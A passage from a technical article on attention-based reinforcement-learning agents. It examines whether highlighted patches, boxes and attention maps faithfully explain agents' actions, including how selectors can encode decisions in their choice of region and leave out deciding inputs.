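The voting uses self-attention, a mechanism best known from language models, which scores how strongly each part of an input relates to every other part. If each row of $X$ contains the colour values of one patch, and $W_k$ and $W_q$ are the learned weights for the keys and queries, the votes $V$ and the total $s_j$ for patch $j$ are

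$$V = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{147}}\,(XW_k)(XW_q)^{\top}\right), \qquad s_j = \sum_{i=1}^{529} V_{ij}.$$

The softmax makes each row of $V$ add up to 1, so every patch distributes the same total weight. Self-attention normally uses these weights to blend parts of the input, but AttentionAgent uses them only to rank the patches.

Tang and colleagues left out the position codes that self-attention networks usually add to their inputs. The selector therefore ranks patches purely by what they contain, and if two patches swapped places, their vote totals would swap with them. The controller has the opposite limitation, since it receives the positions of the patches but not their content. (The positions arrive in order of importance, so their order could give the controller a hint about what each patch contains.)

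The selector also has no access to the controller's memory. If $l(x)$ stands for the ten positions selected from frame $x$, the policy reduces to

$$\pi(a \mid x, m) = A(a \mid l(x),\, m).$$

The formula no longer includes the crop, so once the positions and the memory are fixed, no pixel can change the action, not even one inside the highlighted patches. The content of these patches affects the action only by determining which positions the selector passes on, even though the patches look like the agent's visual input.

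### Training by evolution

The complete agent has 3,667 learned parameters. The key and query layers have 592 each (147 × 4 weights and 4 biases), and the controller has 2,483. A PPO agent that Tang and colleagues tested on the same racing game has 445,955 parameters. An agent built around a world model, a network that learns to compress and predict the game's images, has about 4.7 million.

Sorting the patches and keeping the top ten gives the selector no useful gradient. Tang and colleagues avoided this problem by training the whole agent with an evolutionary algorithm, the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES). In each generation, the algorithm draws 256 sets of parameters from a normal distribution and tests each set in several games. It then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the sets with the highest average scores. The algorithm tracks how every pair of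 parameters varies together, which takes a matrix of about 13 million entries for this agent and would be impractical for a network with millions of parameters.

Each set of parameters gets a single score, averaged over 16 episodes in the racing game. Evolution therefore favours selectors and controllers that work well together, regardless of what information the selected positions give the controller.

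### Scores and selected patches

In CarRacing, the agent drives around a randomly generated track, seen from above. It loses 0.1 points per step and earns up to 1,000 points for covering the track, and a score above 900 counts as solving the task. AttentionAgent averaged 914 over 100 test episodes, with a standard deviation of 15. In DoomTakeCover, a first-person game, the agent moves left and right to avoid fireballs and earns one point for each step it survives, up to 2,100. The threshold for solving this task is 750, and AttentionAgent averaged 1,125, with a standard deviation of 589.

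The selected patches mostly match human intuition. In CarRacing, they lie along the edges of the road and move to the turns before the car changes direction. Most are on the left side, consistent with the car driving anticlockwise around a loop. In DoomTakeCover, they cover fireballs and monsters. When Tang and colleagues sorted patches by importance, the highest-ranked contained fireballs or the red and white markers at turns, and the lowest-ranked were nearly featureless.

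Tang and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned what to attend to as well as where. In a longer account, they explain that this is possible because the selector and the controller evolve as one system. If the selector reliably picks road edges, the controller can treat any position it receives as a road edge. Their conclusion seems right for the agent as a whole, but the controller has no way to detect whether a position still marks the kind of object it marked during training.

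### Changes to the surroundings

Tang and colleagues tested the trained agent in altered versions of both games, without retraining, and compared it with three other agents. One used a world model, one had the same architecture but was evolved as a whole, and one used PPO. The table gives average scores over 100 episodes.

| Test | AttentionAgent | World model | Evolved world model | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
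| CarRacing, unchanged | 914 | 901 | 859 | 865 |
| Road and grass colours shifted | 866 | 655 | 442 | 505 |
| Black bars at both sides | 900 | 166 | 675 | 615 |
| Red blob near the car | 898 | 446 | 833 | 855 |
| DoomTakeCover, unchanged | 1,125 | 959 | | |
| Higher walls | 934 | 243 | | |
| Different floor texture | 1,120 | 218 | | |
| Floating text | 1,035 | 240 | | |

AttentionAgent lost at most 17% of its score in any of these tests, while the world-model agent lost about three quarters in all three Doom variants. Since AttentionAgent's controller receives only positions, a new colour or texture can affect it only by changing which patches the selector picks. If the floating text doesn't get enough votes to enter the top ten, the controller's input stays almost the same. So the tests mainly measure how stable the selector's ranking of patches is.

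These tests were also fairly favourable to the agent. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they chose modifications suited to attention-based methods and did not alter the objects the agent relies on. They write that if those objects changed, their agent might do as badly as agents without this kind of attention, or worse.

### When the patches land somewhere else

The agent failed when the attention vote selected patches on something new. When Tang and colleagues added a fake lane parallel to the real one, the selected patches moved to the fake lane, and the car crossed over and drove along it. A viewer who checked only whether the patches lay along a lane would have missed the failure.

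They also replaced the grass with online videos. The patches landed on a cat's white belly in one video and on a fighting game in another, and the agent failed in both. In *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer*, Tang and Ha (2021) later measured the effect with four background images. AttentionAgent scored 901 with the normal background and between −107 and −56 with the images. Its controller still received 20 numbers, but nothing in them indicated that they no longer marked the road.

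When the background was random noise, the agent trained on normal grass scored −58, and every patch it selected was on the noise. Tang and colleagues then evolved agents from scratch on the noisy background, with different numbers of patches.

| Agent on the noise background | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on grass, 10 patches | −58 | 12 |
| Trained on noise, 5 patches | 452 | 210 |
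| Trained on noise, 10 patches | 577 | 243 |
| Trained on noise, 20 patches | 660 | 259 |

The retrained agents still attended only to noise, yet they could drive around much of the track. A viewer would see noise highlighted in both the first and third rows, although the scores differ by 635 points, and could not tell from the selected regions alone which agent can drive.

The likely explanation is that the positions of the noise patches outline the road. The agent's design supports this inference. The tracks are random, so the controller needs information about each new track as it drives, and the selected positions are its only visual information. If the selector always picks noise, and the road has no noise, the road must lie where the selector picks nothing. More patches would give a finer outline, which fits the rising scores, but the large standard deviations make this weak evidence.

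Tang and colleagues write that the controller appears to learn to avoid the selected locations, while Tang and Ha (2020), in *Using Selective Attention in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, suggest that it estimates the lane's position from the number of patches on the left and right of the screen. A left-right count is a cruder signal than an outline, and the scores don't show which one the controller uses. On either account, the controller steers by the noise's location, and the noise's appearance affects only the selector.

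### The status panel in Doom

In DoomTakeCover, some of the patches land on the status panel at the bottom of the screen, especially on the player's portrait in the middle. The panel has no obvious connection to the fireballs. Tang and colleagues suspect that the controller, which works from positions, uses these points as anchors to estimate its distance from the fireballs.

This is possible, but the portrait never moves, so its coordinates are constants, and a controller that already receives the fireballs' absolute positions could learn a constant of its own. The panel may instead be a default. The selector has to return ten patches on every frame, even if only three contain anything useful, and a high-contrast portrait may fill the remaining places. Then the panel might have no effect on the action, or its selection might indicate that few fireballs are on the screen. The highlighted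 patches look the same under all of these explanations.

### Proto-objects in place of patches

*Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects* (Pinto, 2025) replaces the square patches with proto-objects, which are connected areas of similar colour. The system reduces the image to at most eight colours, finds the connected areas, and describes each with 11 numbers, including its colour, position, size and proportions. A typical frame contains about 11 to 13 proto-objects instead of 529 patches. The selector picks one proto-object, and the controller receives only the two coordinates of that proto-object's centre of mass. The whole agent has 1,406 parameters.

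Pinto also retrained AttentionAgent with the same, smaller training budget. In CarRacing, the proto-object agent averaged 910 and AttentionAgent 889. The proto-object agent achieved its score by selecting the smaller area of grass, which usually lies in the direction that the car has to turn. Like the agents retrained on noise, it can steer by the position of something other than the road, though a viewer might think it was ignoring the road.

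Pinto describes the arrangement as an implicit "agreement" between the selector and the controller. If the selector always picks the same kind of area, the controller doesn't need information about what the area contains. If the selector sometimes picked grass and sometimes road, the controller usually couldn't distinguish them by their coordinates alone. The agreement also makes the agent hard to improve, because a controller adapted to one kind of region performs badly when the selector switches to another, even if the new regions would eventually be more useful.

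### Actions that depend on memory

The proto-object agent's behaviour in DoomTakeCover raises doubts about the most intuitive interpretation of AttentionAgent. The version that selects one proto-object scored 931 and the retrained AttentionAgent scored 959, a difference that was not statistically significant. Yet the proto-object agent ignored the fireballs, because they disappeared when the system reduced the number of colours. It tracked the rightmost monster and moved left and right in a steady rhythm. This works because the monsters aim at the player's current position, so a player who keeps moving is usually gone when the fireball arrives.

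A controller can produce such a rhythm largely from its memory. Pinto suggests that AttentionAgent's controller might also rely on periodic movement and ignore the positions of the fireballs, even though its selector highlights them. Similar scores don't prove that the two agents use the same strategy, but they do show that an agent can score about as well as the retrained AttentionAgent without any information about fireballs. That information can still help, since a version with ten proto-objects and a somewhat larger network scored 1,193 and seemed to respond more to fireballs. But a good score and highlighted fireballs are not enough evidence that AttentionAgent was dodging them.

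Memory can affect the choice of region too. In Sorokin and colleagues' agent, the same 256-number memory helps score the actions and choose the next region. If the memory contains the position of a ball, for example, that information could both place the box on the ball and determine the action. The box and the action would then match even if the action module did not use the crop.

### Features from outside the box

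Features from a wider area are not a problem in AttentionAgent, because it passes on no features. However, Tang and colleagues point out that the same design could pass on the output of a convolutional network centred on each patch, and that this output could describe the whole scene if the network drew on a large enough area. The highlighted patches would still be 7 pixels wide, so they would not show how much of the scene the network had used.

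A convolutional network slides small windows across the image and computes the same features at every position. Later layers do the same with the output of earlier ones, so each number in the final layer depends on a much larger area of the image, called its receptive field. Sorokin and colleagues' selector picks one of the 49 locations in the 7-by-7 final layer of such a network. Dividing an 84-by-84-pixel frame into a 7-by-7 grid gives each location a square of 12 by 12 pixels, but its receptive field is larger. Their layers resemble those of DQN, the standard early Atari network, and with DQN's usual layer sizes, each location has a receptive field of 36 by 36 pixels, nine times the area of its grid square.

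The receptive fields are only 8 pixels apart and overlap so heavily that a single pixel near the centre of the screen can lie inside 25 of the 49 fields. The guarantee therefore doesn't hold for a box that covers only the chosen grid square, because a change just outside the box can alter the features that the action part receives. During training, Sorokin and colleagues also gave the action part the weighted average of all 49 locations on about half of the steps to reduce variance, so it learned partly from blends of the whole screen.

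Suppose the features for region 10 in the shooting game come from an area that extends 12 pixels beyond the box on every side. This area includes the top 12 rows of region 14, where the ship is. The action module could then compare the positions of the bomb and the ship, even though the box contains only the bomb.

### Boxes in the wrong place

Overlapping receptive fields also cause errors in where researchers draw the regions. A common method is to stretch the small grid of attention weights to the size of the frame. Pham and Cangelosi (2025), in *Pay Attention to What and Where?*, worked out how far this moves the highlighted area from the pixels it should mark. Let $W$ be the width of the frame, $L$ the width of the receptive field and $S$ the distance between neighbouring fields. For a point $u$ pixels into the field in column $m$, counted from zero, their formula for the displacement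 simplifies to

$$D = (mS + u) - \frac{WS}{W - L + S}\left(m + \frac{u}{L}\right).$$

The first term is the point's actual position, and the second is where the stretched map places it. With DQN's layers, $W = 84$, $L = 36$ and $S = 8$. For the centre of a field, $u = 18$ and the displacement is $12 - 4m$ pixels. It is zero in the middle column and 12 pixels, the full width of a grid square, at the left and right edges. The same error occurs vertically. Near a corner of the screen, the highlighted square could therefore lie beside the object that produced the features.

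If the fields don't overlap, $S = L$ and the displacement is zero everywhere. Pham and Cangelosi based their Interpretable Feature Extractor on this fact. Its first layers use windows that don't overlap, and a soft attention mask then weights the resulting features. The network applies ordinary overlapping layers, which learn more efficiently, only after the mask, so that the mask acts before information from neighbouring areas mixes.

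Pham and Cangelosi tested the extractor on 57 Atari games and reported two averages of its scores, with 100% representing human performance. The complete version reached 944% and 157%. A version with overlapping windows before the mask reached 955% and 146%, and one without the later overlapping layers reached 896% and 134%. Accurate placement therefore seems to do little harm to scores as long as the network can mix the features afterwards.

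They also compared their masks with those of Mott and colleagues' soft-attention agent, which produces several attention maps at once. In Space Invaders, attention on the enemies was shifted towards the top left in one map and towards the bottom left in another. The formula can't explain this difference, because it gives the same displacement for every map at a given location. A more likely cause is that several overlapping fields contain the same enemy, and each map gives the most weight to a different field. Pham and Cangelosi call this the one-to-many problem.

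Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019), in *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, instead shaded each location's whole receptive field in proportion to the location's attention weight. This shows more accurately where the information could have come from, but the picture is blurrier. They also built a network with smaller fields, which gave sharper pictures and lower scores. That network also summed its features across all locations, which discards information about position and may explain more of the drop in scores than the smaller fields do. When they added only this summing to their ordinary network, its score in the driving game Enduro fell from 5,094 to 1,917.

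For hard attention, the simplest solution is to crop the pixels before computing any features, as Mnih et al. and James and Davison did. Elsayed et al. instead limited the receptive field of Saccader's classifying part to the patch size, so boxes drawn around the patches accurately show which pixels the classification uses.

Tang and Ha later tried to make AttentionAgent cope with new backgrounds. In their 2021 system, a learned layer combines 256 patches into 1,024 codes, and the selector picks ten of the codes. The new agent scored 801 with the normal background and between 171 and 661 with the four images on which AttentionAgent had scored below zero. But each code is a weighted average of patches from the entire frame, so the selected codes have no location on the screen to mark with a box. Tang and Ha instead highlighted the patches with the most weight in the learned layer. These patches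 lie along the edges of the road, as they did in the original agent, but the controller is no longer limited to information from them.

The Interpretable Feature Extractor's mask is soft, so later layers could amplify the small values that remain outside the highlighted areas. Pham and Cangelosi judged the masks by eye, which can show that they look sharp and plausible but not that they are faithful. Even an accurately placed mask can mislead. The main version of their agent receives four frames at once, so the mask marks a moving object's recent path as well as its current position. If a viewer sees the mask over only the newest frame, part of the highlighted area may be empty background that the object has just left.

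## How the choice of region can carry the decision by itself

A selector that receives the whole frame has enough information to choose the action itself. In the shooting game, it could work out that the ship should move right and pass this on through the number of the region it picks. The grid has four columns and the agent has four actions, so training could produce a code like this one:

| Column | Regions | Action |
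|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 5, 9, 13 | Left |
| 2 | 2, 6, 10, 14 | Right |
| 3 | 3, 7, 11, 15 | Fire |
| 4 | 4, 8, 12, 16 | Wait |

The action module then reads the action from the region's column and ignores the 441 pixels in the crop. This is encoding, where the choice of region determines the action whatever the crop contains. On the frame with the bomb, the selector computes "right" and picks region 10, which is in the second column, so an observer sees the same box and the same move as before. The architectural guarantee about pixels outside the region still holds, but now no pixel inside region 10 can change the action either.

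The code is hard to spot because each action has four regions, and the selector can choose whichever one contains something interesting. If each region has a one-in-three chance of containing an object, independently of the others, at least one of an action's four regions contains an object about 80% of the time. The selector could therefore place about four out of five boxes on something that looks like a reason for the action.

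### Any policy can be turned into a code

Take any deterministic policy $\mu$, where $\mu(x, m)$ is the action it takes given frame $x$ and memory $m$. If there are at least as many regions as actions, each action $a$ can have its own region $g(a)$. Now define a selector and an action module by

$$S(l \mid x, m) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } l = g(\mu(x, m)) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad A(a \mid c,\, l,\, m) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } l = g(a) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

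(If some regions belong to no action, the selector never picks them, so it doesn't matter what the action module does there.) In the two-step formula, the only region with a nonzero probability is $g(\mu(x, m))$, so

$$\pi(a \mid x, m) = A(a \mid c_l(x),\, l,\, m)\ \text{ with } l = g(\mu(x, m)),$$

which is 1 if $g(a) = g(\mu(x, m))$ and 0 otherwise. Since no two actions share a region, this means $a = \mu(x, m)$. The new policy takes the same action as $\mu$ every time, so it produces the same episodes with the same probabilities and has the same expected return. The crop $c$ plays no part in it.

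The proof assumes that the memory develops as it would under $\mu$. This holds if the memory is updated from the whole frame, and the assumption is unnecessary if $\mu$ uses only the current frame. If the memory is updated only from the crops, choosing different regions changes it, so the result covers only policies that don't need memory. The same construction works for stochastic policies if the selector draws region $g(a)$ with the same probability that $\mu$ takes action $a$.

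Training that uses only the return therefore has no reason to prefer a policy that uses its crops, and sometimes it has a reason to prefer one that encodes. Suppose three frames are equally common, and that the right action earns 10 and any other action 5:

| Frame | Region 10 (above the ship) | Region 11 (to its right) | Right action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Bomb | Empty | Right |
| B | Bomb | Bomb | Left |
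| C | Empty | Empty | Fire |

If the selector always picks region 10, the action module can't distinguish frame A from frame B, and the best possible average is 8.3. Always picking region 11 causes the same problem with A and C. A selector that picks region 10 on frames A and C and region 11 on frame B allows an average of 10, because the action module can now treat "region 10, with a bomb" as frame A. In this game, a policy without memory can reach that average only if the region's number helps determine the action.

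### How much information a choice of region can carry

A choice among $N$ options can carry at most $\log_2 N$ bits. Choosing one of the 16 regions in the shooting game can therefore carry up to 4 bits, which is more than the 2 bits needed to specify one of four actions. The table applies the same calculation to selectors from earlier sections.

| What the selector chooses | Capacity in bits |
|---|---|
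| One of 16 regions (shooting game) | 4 |
| One of 49 locations (Sorokin and colleagues) | 5.6 |
| One of 16,384 pixels (James and Davison) | 14 |
| 10 of 529 patches, ignoring their order (Tang and colleagues) | 68.6 |
| 10 of 529 patches, in order (Tang and colleagues) | 90.3 |

The 90-bit figure is $\log_2(529 \times 528 \times \dots \times 520)$. Even a choice among 49 locations is more than enough to specify one of the 18 actions in the full Atari set, which takes 4.2 bits. The 90 bits could specify each of the three controls in CarRacing to about one part in a billion.

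These are upper limits. A selector that draws its regions partly at random conveys less, because the action module can't separate the message from the noise. With the probabilities from the first section (0.7, 0.2 and 0.1), the randomness takes up about 1.2 bits, so a selector this random on every frame could pass on at most 2.8 of its 4 bits. A selector may also be too simple to compute anything useful to send.

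### Classifying a digit with one pixel

The best-known demonstration of encoding comes from labelled prediction. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, studied methods that are meant to show which inputs matter for each example. A selector picks a few inputs, a predictor guesses the label from them, and the two train together to maximise the average of

$$\log q(y \mid \text{selected inputs}) - \lambda R.$$

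Here $q$ is the probability the predictor assigns to the correct label $y$, $R$ is a penalty that grows with the number of inputs selected, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Their first lemma assumes that the input fully determines the label and that there are at least as many inputs as possible labels. Under these assumptions, the best solution selects at most one input per example, however many inputs the label really depends on. The proof counts the available messages. With $D$ inputs, the number of ways to select at most $j$ of them is

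$$\sum_{i=0}^{j} \binom{D}{i}.$$

For $j = 1$ there are $D + 1$ possible selections, which is already more than the number of labels. The selector can therefore determine the label itself and encode it in the choice of a single input, and any solution that selects more inputs incurs a higher penalty. Another lemma extends the argument to uncertain labels, where each selection encodes a list of probabilities. An image of 784 pixels allows more than 300,000 selections of at most two pixels, enough to encode very small differences in those probabilities.

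The researchers then tested L2X, an existing method of this kind, on images of handwritten digits. When L2X could select only one pixel per image, its predictor still identified 96.0% of the digits, compared with 97.8% for a model that received the whole image. A single pixel in such an image is usually either black or white, so it can't distinguish ten digits. A separate model that had never trained with the selector identified 11.4% of the digits from the same pixels, about as many as by guessing.

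On chest X-rays, where the task was to detect an enlarged heart, L2X reached 75.0% with its own predictor and 54.0% with the separate model. Two radiologists ranked its selections last of four methods on average. The encoding was fairly easy to notice in both cases because the training did not reward plausible selections.

### The enemy that never gets a box

The second lemma of Jethani and colleagues concerns a subtler problem, in which the predictor does use the selected inputs, but the selection omits the inputs that determined the choice, which they call control-flow features. Their example is a blood test for heart damage in patients with chest pain. If the result is abnormal, a heart scan is the best guide to the patient's risk. If it is normal, a chest X-ray may be better. A selector that picks the scan or the X-ray accordingly never needs to select the blood test, because the predictor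 can infer the result from which image it received.

The lemma applies to labels that come from a decision tree in which some inputs determine the branch and different inputs determine the label at the end of each branch. With a penalty on the number of selected inputs, the best solution leaves out the inputs that only determine the branch.

A game can have the same structure. Suppose an agent collects treasure in a maze and has to escape when an enemy approaches. Its selector receives the whole frame but can pick only one region.

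| Enemy | Region chosen | What the crop shows | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | Exit | Open gate | Run to the gate |
| Near | Exit | Closed gate | Hide |
| Far | Treasure | Treasure | Walk to it |
| Far | Treasure | Empty chest | Explore |

The action module does use the crop, since an open gate and a closed one lead to different actions. But the enemy determines whether the agent flees, and it never gets a box. An observer could watch hundreds of episodes and conclude that this agent seeks exits and ignores enemies. Leaving the enemy out also makes sense, because a box on the enemy would leave none to show whether the gate is open.

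In *Hide&Seek*, Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) proved a more general version that requires neither a decision tree nor different inputs at the end of each branch. It applies to any input that matters only through the range it falls in, such as whether a temperature is above or below 20°C. The selector can leave out the temperature on every warm day, and the predictor can treat a missing temperature as "warm". Their proof shows that some solution scores better in training than the intended one while leaving the input out at least as often as its most common range occurs. In their tests, that range occurred half the time. The deciding input mattered in every case, but INVASE, another jointly trained method, selected it in about 51% of cases and L2X in about 58%.

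The match with theory is suggestive, but Ellinson and colleagues point out that their result only shows that such a solution exists. Training may not find it, or may find one that leaves out the deciding input more often. In one set of runs with slightly correlated inputs, INVASE selected that input only 6% of the time.

### What carries over to reinforcement learning

The ability to encode carries over fully to policies, since the proof for them uses no labels and no penalty, but the preference for encoding carries over only in part. In the lemmas, that preference comes from the penalty, which is lower for an encoded selection than for an honest one that predicts equally well. A policy that always picks exactly one region incurs no such penalty. If one crop contains everything the action requires, honest and encoding policies earn the same return, and which one training produces depends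 on chance or the details of training. If one crop isn't enough, as in the three-frame game and the maze, encoding policies earn a higher return.

L2X is the closer comparison to hard attention because it fixes the number of selections instead of penalizing them. Jethani and colleagues note that L2X can still encode the prediction in its choice of features, even when that number is the smallest that allows good accuracy. Hard attention usually has a similarly tight limit.

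A code is probably harder to learn from rewards than from labels. It works only if the selector and the action module both use it, and one is hard to find from a return that mixes the effects of hundreds of choices. But a code could start by chance. If the selector happens to pick region 10 slightly more often when moving right increases the return, the action module can get a higher return by moving right whenever it receives region 10. That makes region 10 a better choice on those frames, even if the action module never uses the contents of the crop.

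Sahni and Isbell provide some indirect evidence that a precise code is hard to learn from rewards. Their selector trained on the task's reward chose its windows much more randomly than the one trained on prediction error, even though both had the same incentive to explore. Choices this random can't carry much information. They suspect that the task's reward did not give the selector a clear and consistent signal, but they tested only two simple environments.

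### A selection is only as interpretable as its selector

Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, drew a broader conclusion from the possibility of encoding. They studied text classifiers in which a selector extracts words and a second network makes the prediction from those words alone. Their argument builds a misleading classifier in stages:

1. Train an ordinary, opaque classifier on whole reviews.
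2. Add a selector that extracts the first word if the opaque classifier's verdict is positive, and the first two words if it is negative.
3. Train a second classifier to reproduce the verdict from the extracted words. It only has to count them.
4. Replace the selector's rule with one that extracts the three most positive or the three most negative words, depending on the verdict. The selections now look sensible.
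5. Train a single network to imitate the opaque classifier and the selector together. The result looks like any other model of this kind.

The second classifier receives only the extracted words, but the opaque classifier in the first stage has already made the decision. Zheng and colleagues conclude that accepting a selection without understanding how the selector chose it is no better than accepting an opaque model's prediction. They compare the selection to the features an image classifier computes just before its final layer. The output depends only on those features, yet few people would call them an explanation, because an opaque network produced them.

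They also tested how well people could understand two trained selectors. Replacing one word in a film review with a synonym changed the selection in 34% of cases for one model and 23% for the other, even though the prediction stayed the same. For the first model, more than 70% of the changes affected words other than the replaced one. Graduate students with machine learning experience saw ten examples of a model's selections, then tried to match selections to the original and altered sentences. The students got 45 of 80 right, where guessing would give about 40.

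These results show that the selectors were erratic and hard to predict, but they aren't evidence of encoding. An unstable selector may just be choosing among several words that would work equally well.

The argument seems right about why a policy acted, but it is less convincing as a claim that the selection is worthless. If separate evidence shows that the action module responds to the bomb's pixels, the box helps explain the action, even when nobody understands why the selector chose that region. In the maze, a box on the exit, together with evidence that the action module uses the crop, would correctly explain why the agent ran instead of hiding, but not why it was fleeing.

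### A formal definition of encoding

The column code and the maze differ in whether the action module uses the crop. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, proposed a definition that covers both. Their definition is about predicting a label, but they allow the label to be a model's own output, so it can also be applied to a policy's actions. Let $E_l$ be 1 if the selector picks region $l$ and 0 otherwise. Leaving memory aside, the selector encodes if, for some selections that actually occur,

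$$P(a \mid c_l(x) = c,\; E_l = 1) \neq P(a \mid c_l(x) = c).$$

Both sides give the probability of the action on frames where region $l$ looks like this, but the left-hand side includes only the frames where the selector picks the region, while the right-hand side includes them all. If the two differ, the selector's choice of the region carries information about the action that the region's appearance doesn't.

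In the three-frame game, region 10 contains a bomb on frames A and B. From that picture alone, "right" and "left" are equally likely. If we also know that the selector picked region 10, the frame must be A and "right" is certain. The policy therefore encodes, although its action module needs the crop to distinguish A from C. Puli and colleagues also measure the amount of encoding, as the average information that $E_l$ provides about the output once the crop is known. In this game, $E_l$ provides 1 bit on frame A and 0 on the others, or a third of a bit on average.

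A selector can read the whole frame without encoding. If every frame contains exactly one bomb and the selector always picks the region with the bomb, then a bomb in region 10 already implies that the selector picked region 10, so the choice adds no information beyond the region's contents. A selector that always picks the same region can't encode either. Puli and colleagues describe selections without encoding as "what you see is what you get", because the selected values contain all the information that the selection provides about the output.

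The definition also covers a selector that disguises the reason for its decision without relying on the region's position. In the review "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great", a selector can classify the review as negative because of "not great", then select "terrible" because that word is a stronger sign of a negative review. Similarly, a game-playing selector could choose to move right because of a bonus item on the right, then select a region with a bomb that usually makes the agent move right. Withholding the region's number from the action module would prevent the column code, but it wouldn't prevent this kind of disguise.

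The definition is hard to apply to games partly because the probabilities depend on which frames occur, and the policy's actions influence which frames occur. A policy might encode its decision in the choice of region in one level but not in another where the bombs never fall in pairs.

### How often trained networks encode

Nobody appears to have measured how often game-playing agents with hard attention encode their actions in their choice of region. The closest evidence comes from text classifiers. Plyler and Chi (2025), in *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, trained networks to pick one sentence from a beer or hotel review and classify the review from it. They observed this kind of collusion "in most cases", usually through position. The network selected the first sentence for one class and any later sentence for the other.

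The reviews had about ten sentences on average, so the choice of sentence could carry about 3.3 bits when the classifier needed only one. The shooting game has a similar problem, although the networks here learned from labels. Plyler and Chi avoided the problem by keeping only versions of the network that selected from roughly the same positions for both classes. This filter would not work well in a game, where position and action should often be related, as when a bomb on the left is a good reason to move right.

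Researchers working on such text classifiers call this problem degeneration and have tried many remedies. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) describes several that add a module with access to the full text, to keep the selector and the predictor from settling on uninformative words, and one that makes the two share an encoder.

Puli and colleagues found the maze problem in a task that closely resembles hard attention. They divided each image into four patches, two with animals and two with colours. A colour determined which of the two animals set the label, and the selector could pick only one patch. On every image, it picked the animal that set the label, so its selection left out the colour.

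### Designs that leave less room to encode

The strongest protection is a selector that doesn't use the current frame, because new information in the frame can then affect the action only through the crop. In the three-frame game, this selector has to pick a region without information about whether A, B or C is coming, so the average return can't exceed 8.3. Some of the gap in return between these agents and full-view agents may therefore come from this restriction.

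The selector can still use the region to pass on a decision based on earlier frames. In Mnih and colleagues' design, this would gain little, since the network computes both the action and the next location from the same memory. In Querido and colleagues' design, the selector and the action module have separate memories, so passing on a decision could be useful, but the action module doesn't receive the coordinates and would have to recognise the location from the crop. Both designs also add random noise to the chosen coordinates, which obscures any information encoded in small differences in position. In the maze, a selector that passed on decisions this way would have to look at the enemy before it could react to it, so its box would be on the enemy in some earlier frame.

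Many designs lose this protection because they process the full image, or a shrunken copy, before choosing a location. *Near-Optimal Glimpse Sequences for Improved Hard Attention Neural Network Training* (2019) notes that much of the later work does this to make training easier.

A small selector gives weaker protection. A selector that can't compute the right action can't encode it in its choice of region, which makes a complete code like the one in the shooting game less likely. AttentionAgent's selector, for example, has 1,184 parameters and no memory. But the maze selector only needs to detect whether an enemy is near, which a very small network could do. So even a small selector may hide what determines its choice of region.

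A selector trained without the task's reward, as in Sahni and Isbell's work, isn't rewarded for developing a code, but the action module can still exploit any pattern in its choices. For example, if a selector trained to find prediction errors always selects the region containing an enemy that changes direction, an action module that receives the region's number can learn to dodge whenever a certain region is selected, without using the crop.

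Other remedies change what the predictor can learn. Ellinson and colleagues replace unselected inputs with random values from the data instead of a blank, so that the predictor can't easily tell which inputs were replaced. Their method identified the deciding input in a median of 100% of cases. However, leakage is provably impossible only if the replacements fit the selected inputs perfectly, and theirs do not. In a game, filling the other 15 regions from a different frame might produce two ships, which would reveal the replacement. The method also blends inputs instead of making a hard choice.

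Jethani and colleagues instead train the predictor on random selections, so that it never learns the selector's code. When there was no fixed limit on the number of inputs it could select, their method, REAL-X, selected the control-flow feature every time. But in the four-patch task of Puli and colleagues, where it could pick only one patch, it left out the colour. An agent trained this way would be unlikely to develop the column code, but with a single region it could still flee from an enemy it never selects. With two regions, the selector would do better to pick both the enemy and the exit, because an action module trained on random regions can't infer from the exit alone that it should run.

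## How soft attention maps compare

A policy with soft attention assigns a weight to every region instead of selecting one, so ordinary gradients can train the whole network. An observer can lay these weights over the screen as a map, much like the box that marks a hard selector's choice, but the map supports weaker conclusions than the box.

### From frame to map

The Atari agent that Mott and colleagues built processes each frame as follows:

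1. Convolutional layers, followed by a recurrent layer, turn the 210-by-160-pixel frame into a grid of 27 by 20 locations. Each of the 540 locations has 128 numbers.
2. The network splits these into a key of 8 numbers, which it uses for matching, and a value of 120 numbers, which holds the content to pass on.
3. It appends the same 64 numbers to both. This spatial basis is a fixed code for the location's position, made from products of waves such as $\cos(\pi u i/h)\cos(\pi v j/w)$, where $i$ and $j$ are the row and column, $h$ and $w$ are the height and width of the grid, and $u$ and $v$ set the frequencies.
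4. A small network turns the memory, as it stood after the previous step, into four queries of 72 numbers each.
5. For each query, the network multiplies the query with every location's key, adds up the products to get a score, and converts the 540 scores into weights with a softmax.
6. It averages the values using these weights, which gives one answer of 184 numbers per query.
7. The memory takes in the four answers, the queries, the last action and the last reward. From the updated memory, the network computes the action and an estimate of the return.

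With $q$ for a query, and $k_l$ and $v_l$ for the key and value of location $l$, the weight $\alpha_l$ and the answer $z$ are

$$\alpha_l = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_l)}{\sum_{j=1}^{540} \exp(q \cdot k_j)}, \qquad z = \sum_{l=1}^{540} \alpha_l\, v_l.$$

Lovering (2019) reimplements the agent in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* and notes that the softmax runs over the grid separately for each query, so each of the four maps adds up to 1. An average doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so without the spatial basis the answer could show that there is a bomb but not where it is.

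The policy computes its queries from memory alone and its keys from the current frame, so the memory determines what the policy searches for and the frame determines where the weight lands. If a bomb appears, the map can move to it at once, unlike a region that a selector chose before the frame arrived.

### What a small weight means

Suppose a query in the shooting game matches bombs. It scores region 10, which contains the bomb, at 5; region 3, which contains the enemy, at 2; and the other 14 regions at 0. The softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.874 for region 10, 0.044 for region 3 and 0.006 for each of the rest. On the map, region 10 would be bright and almost everything else dark.

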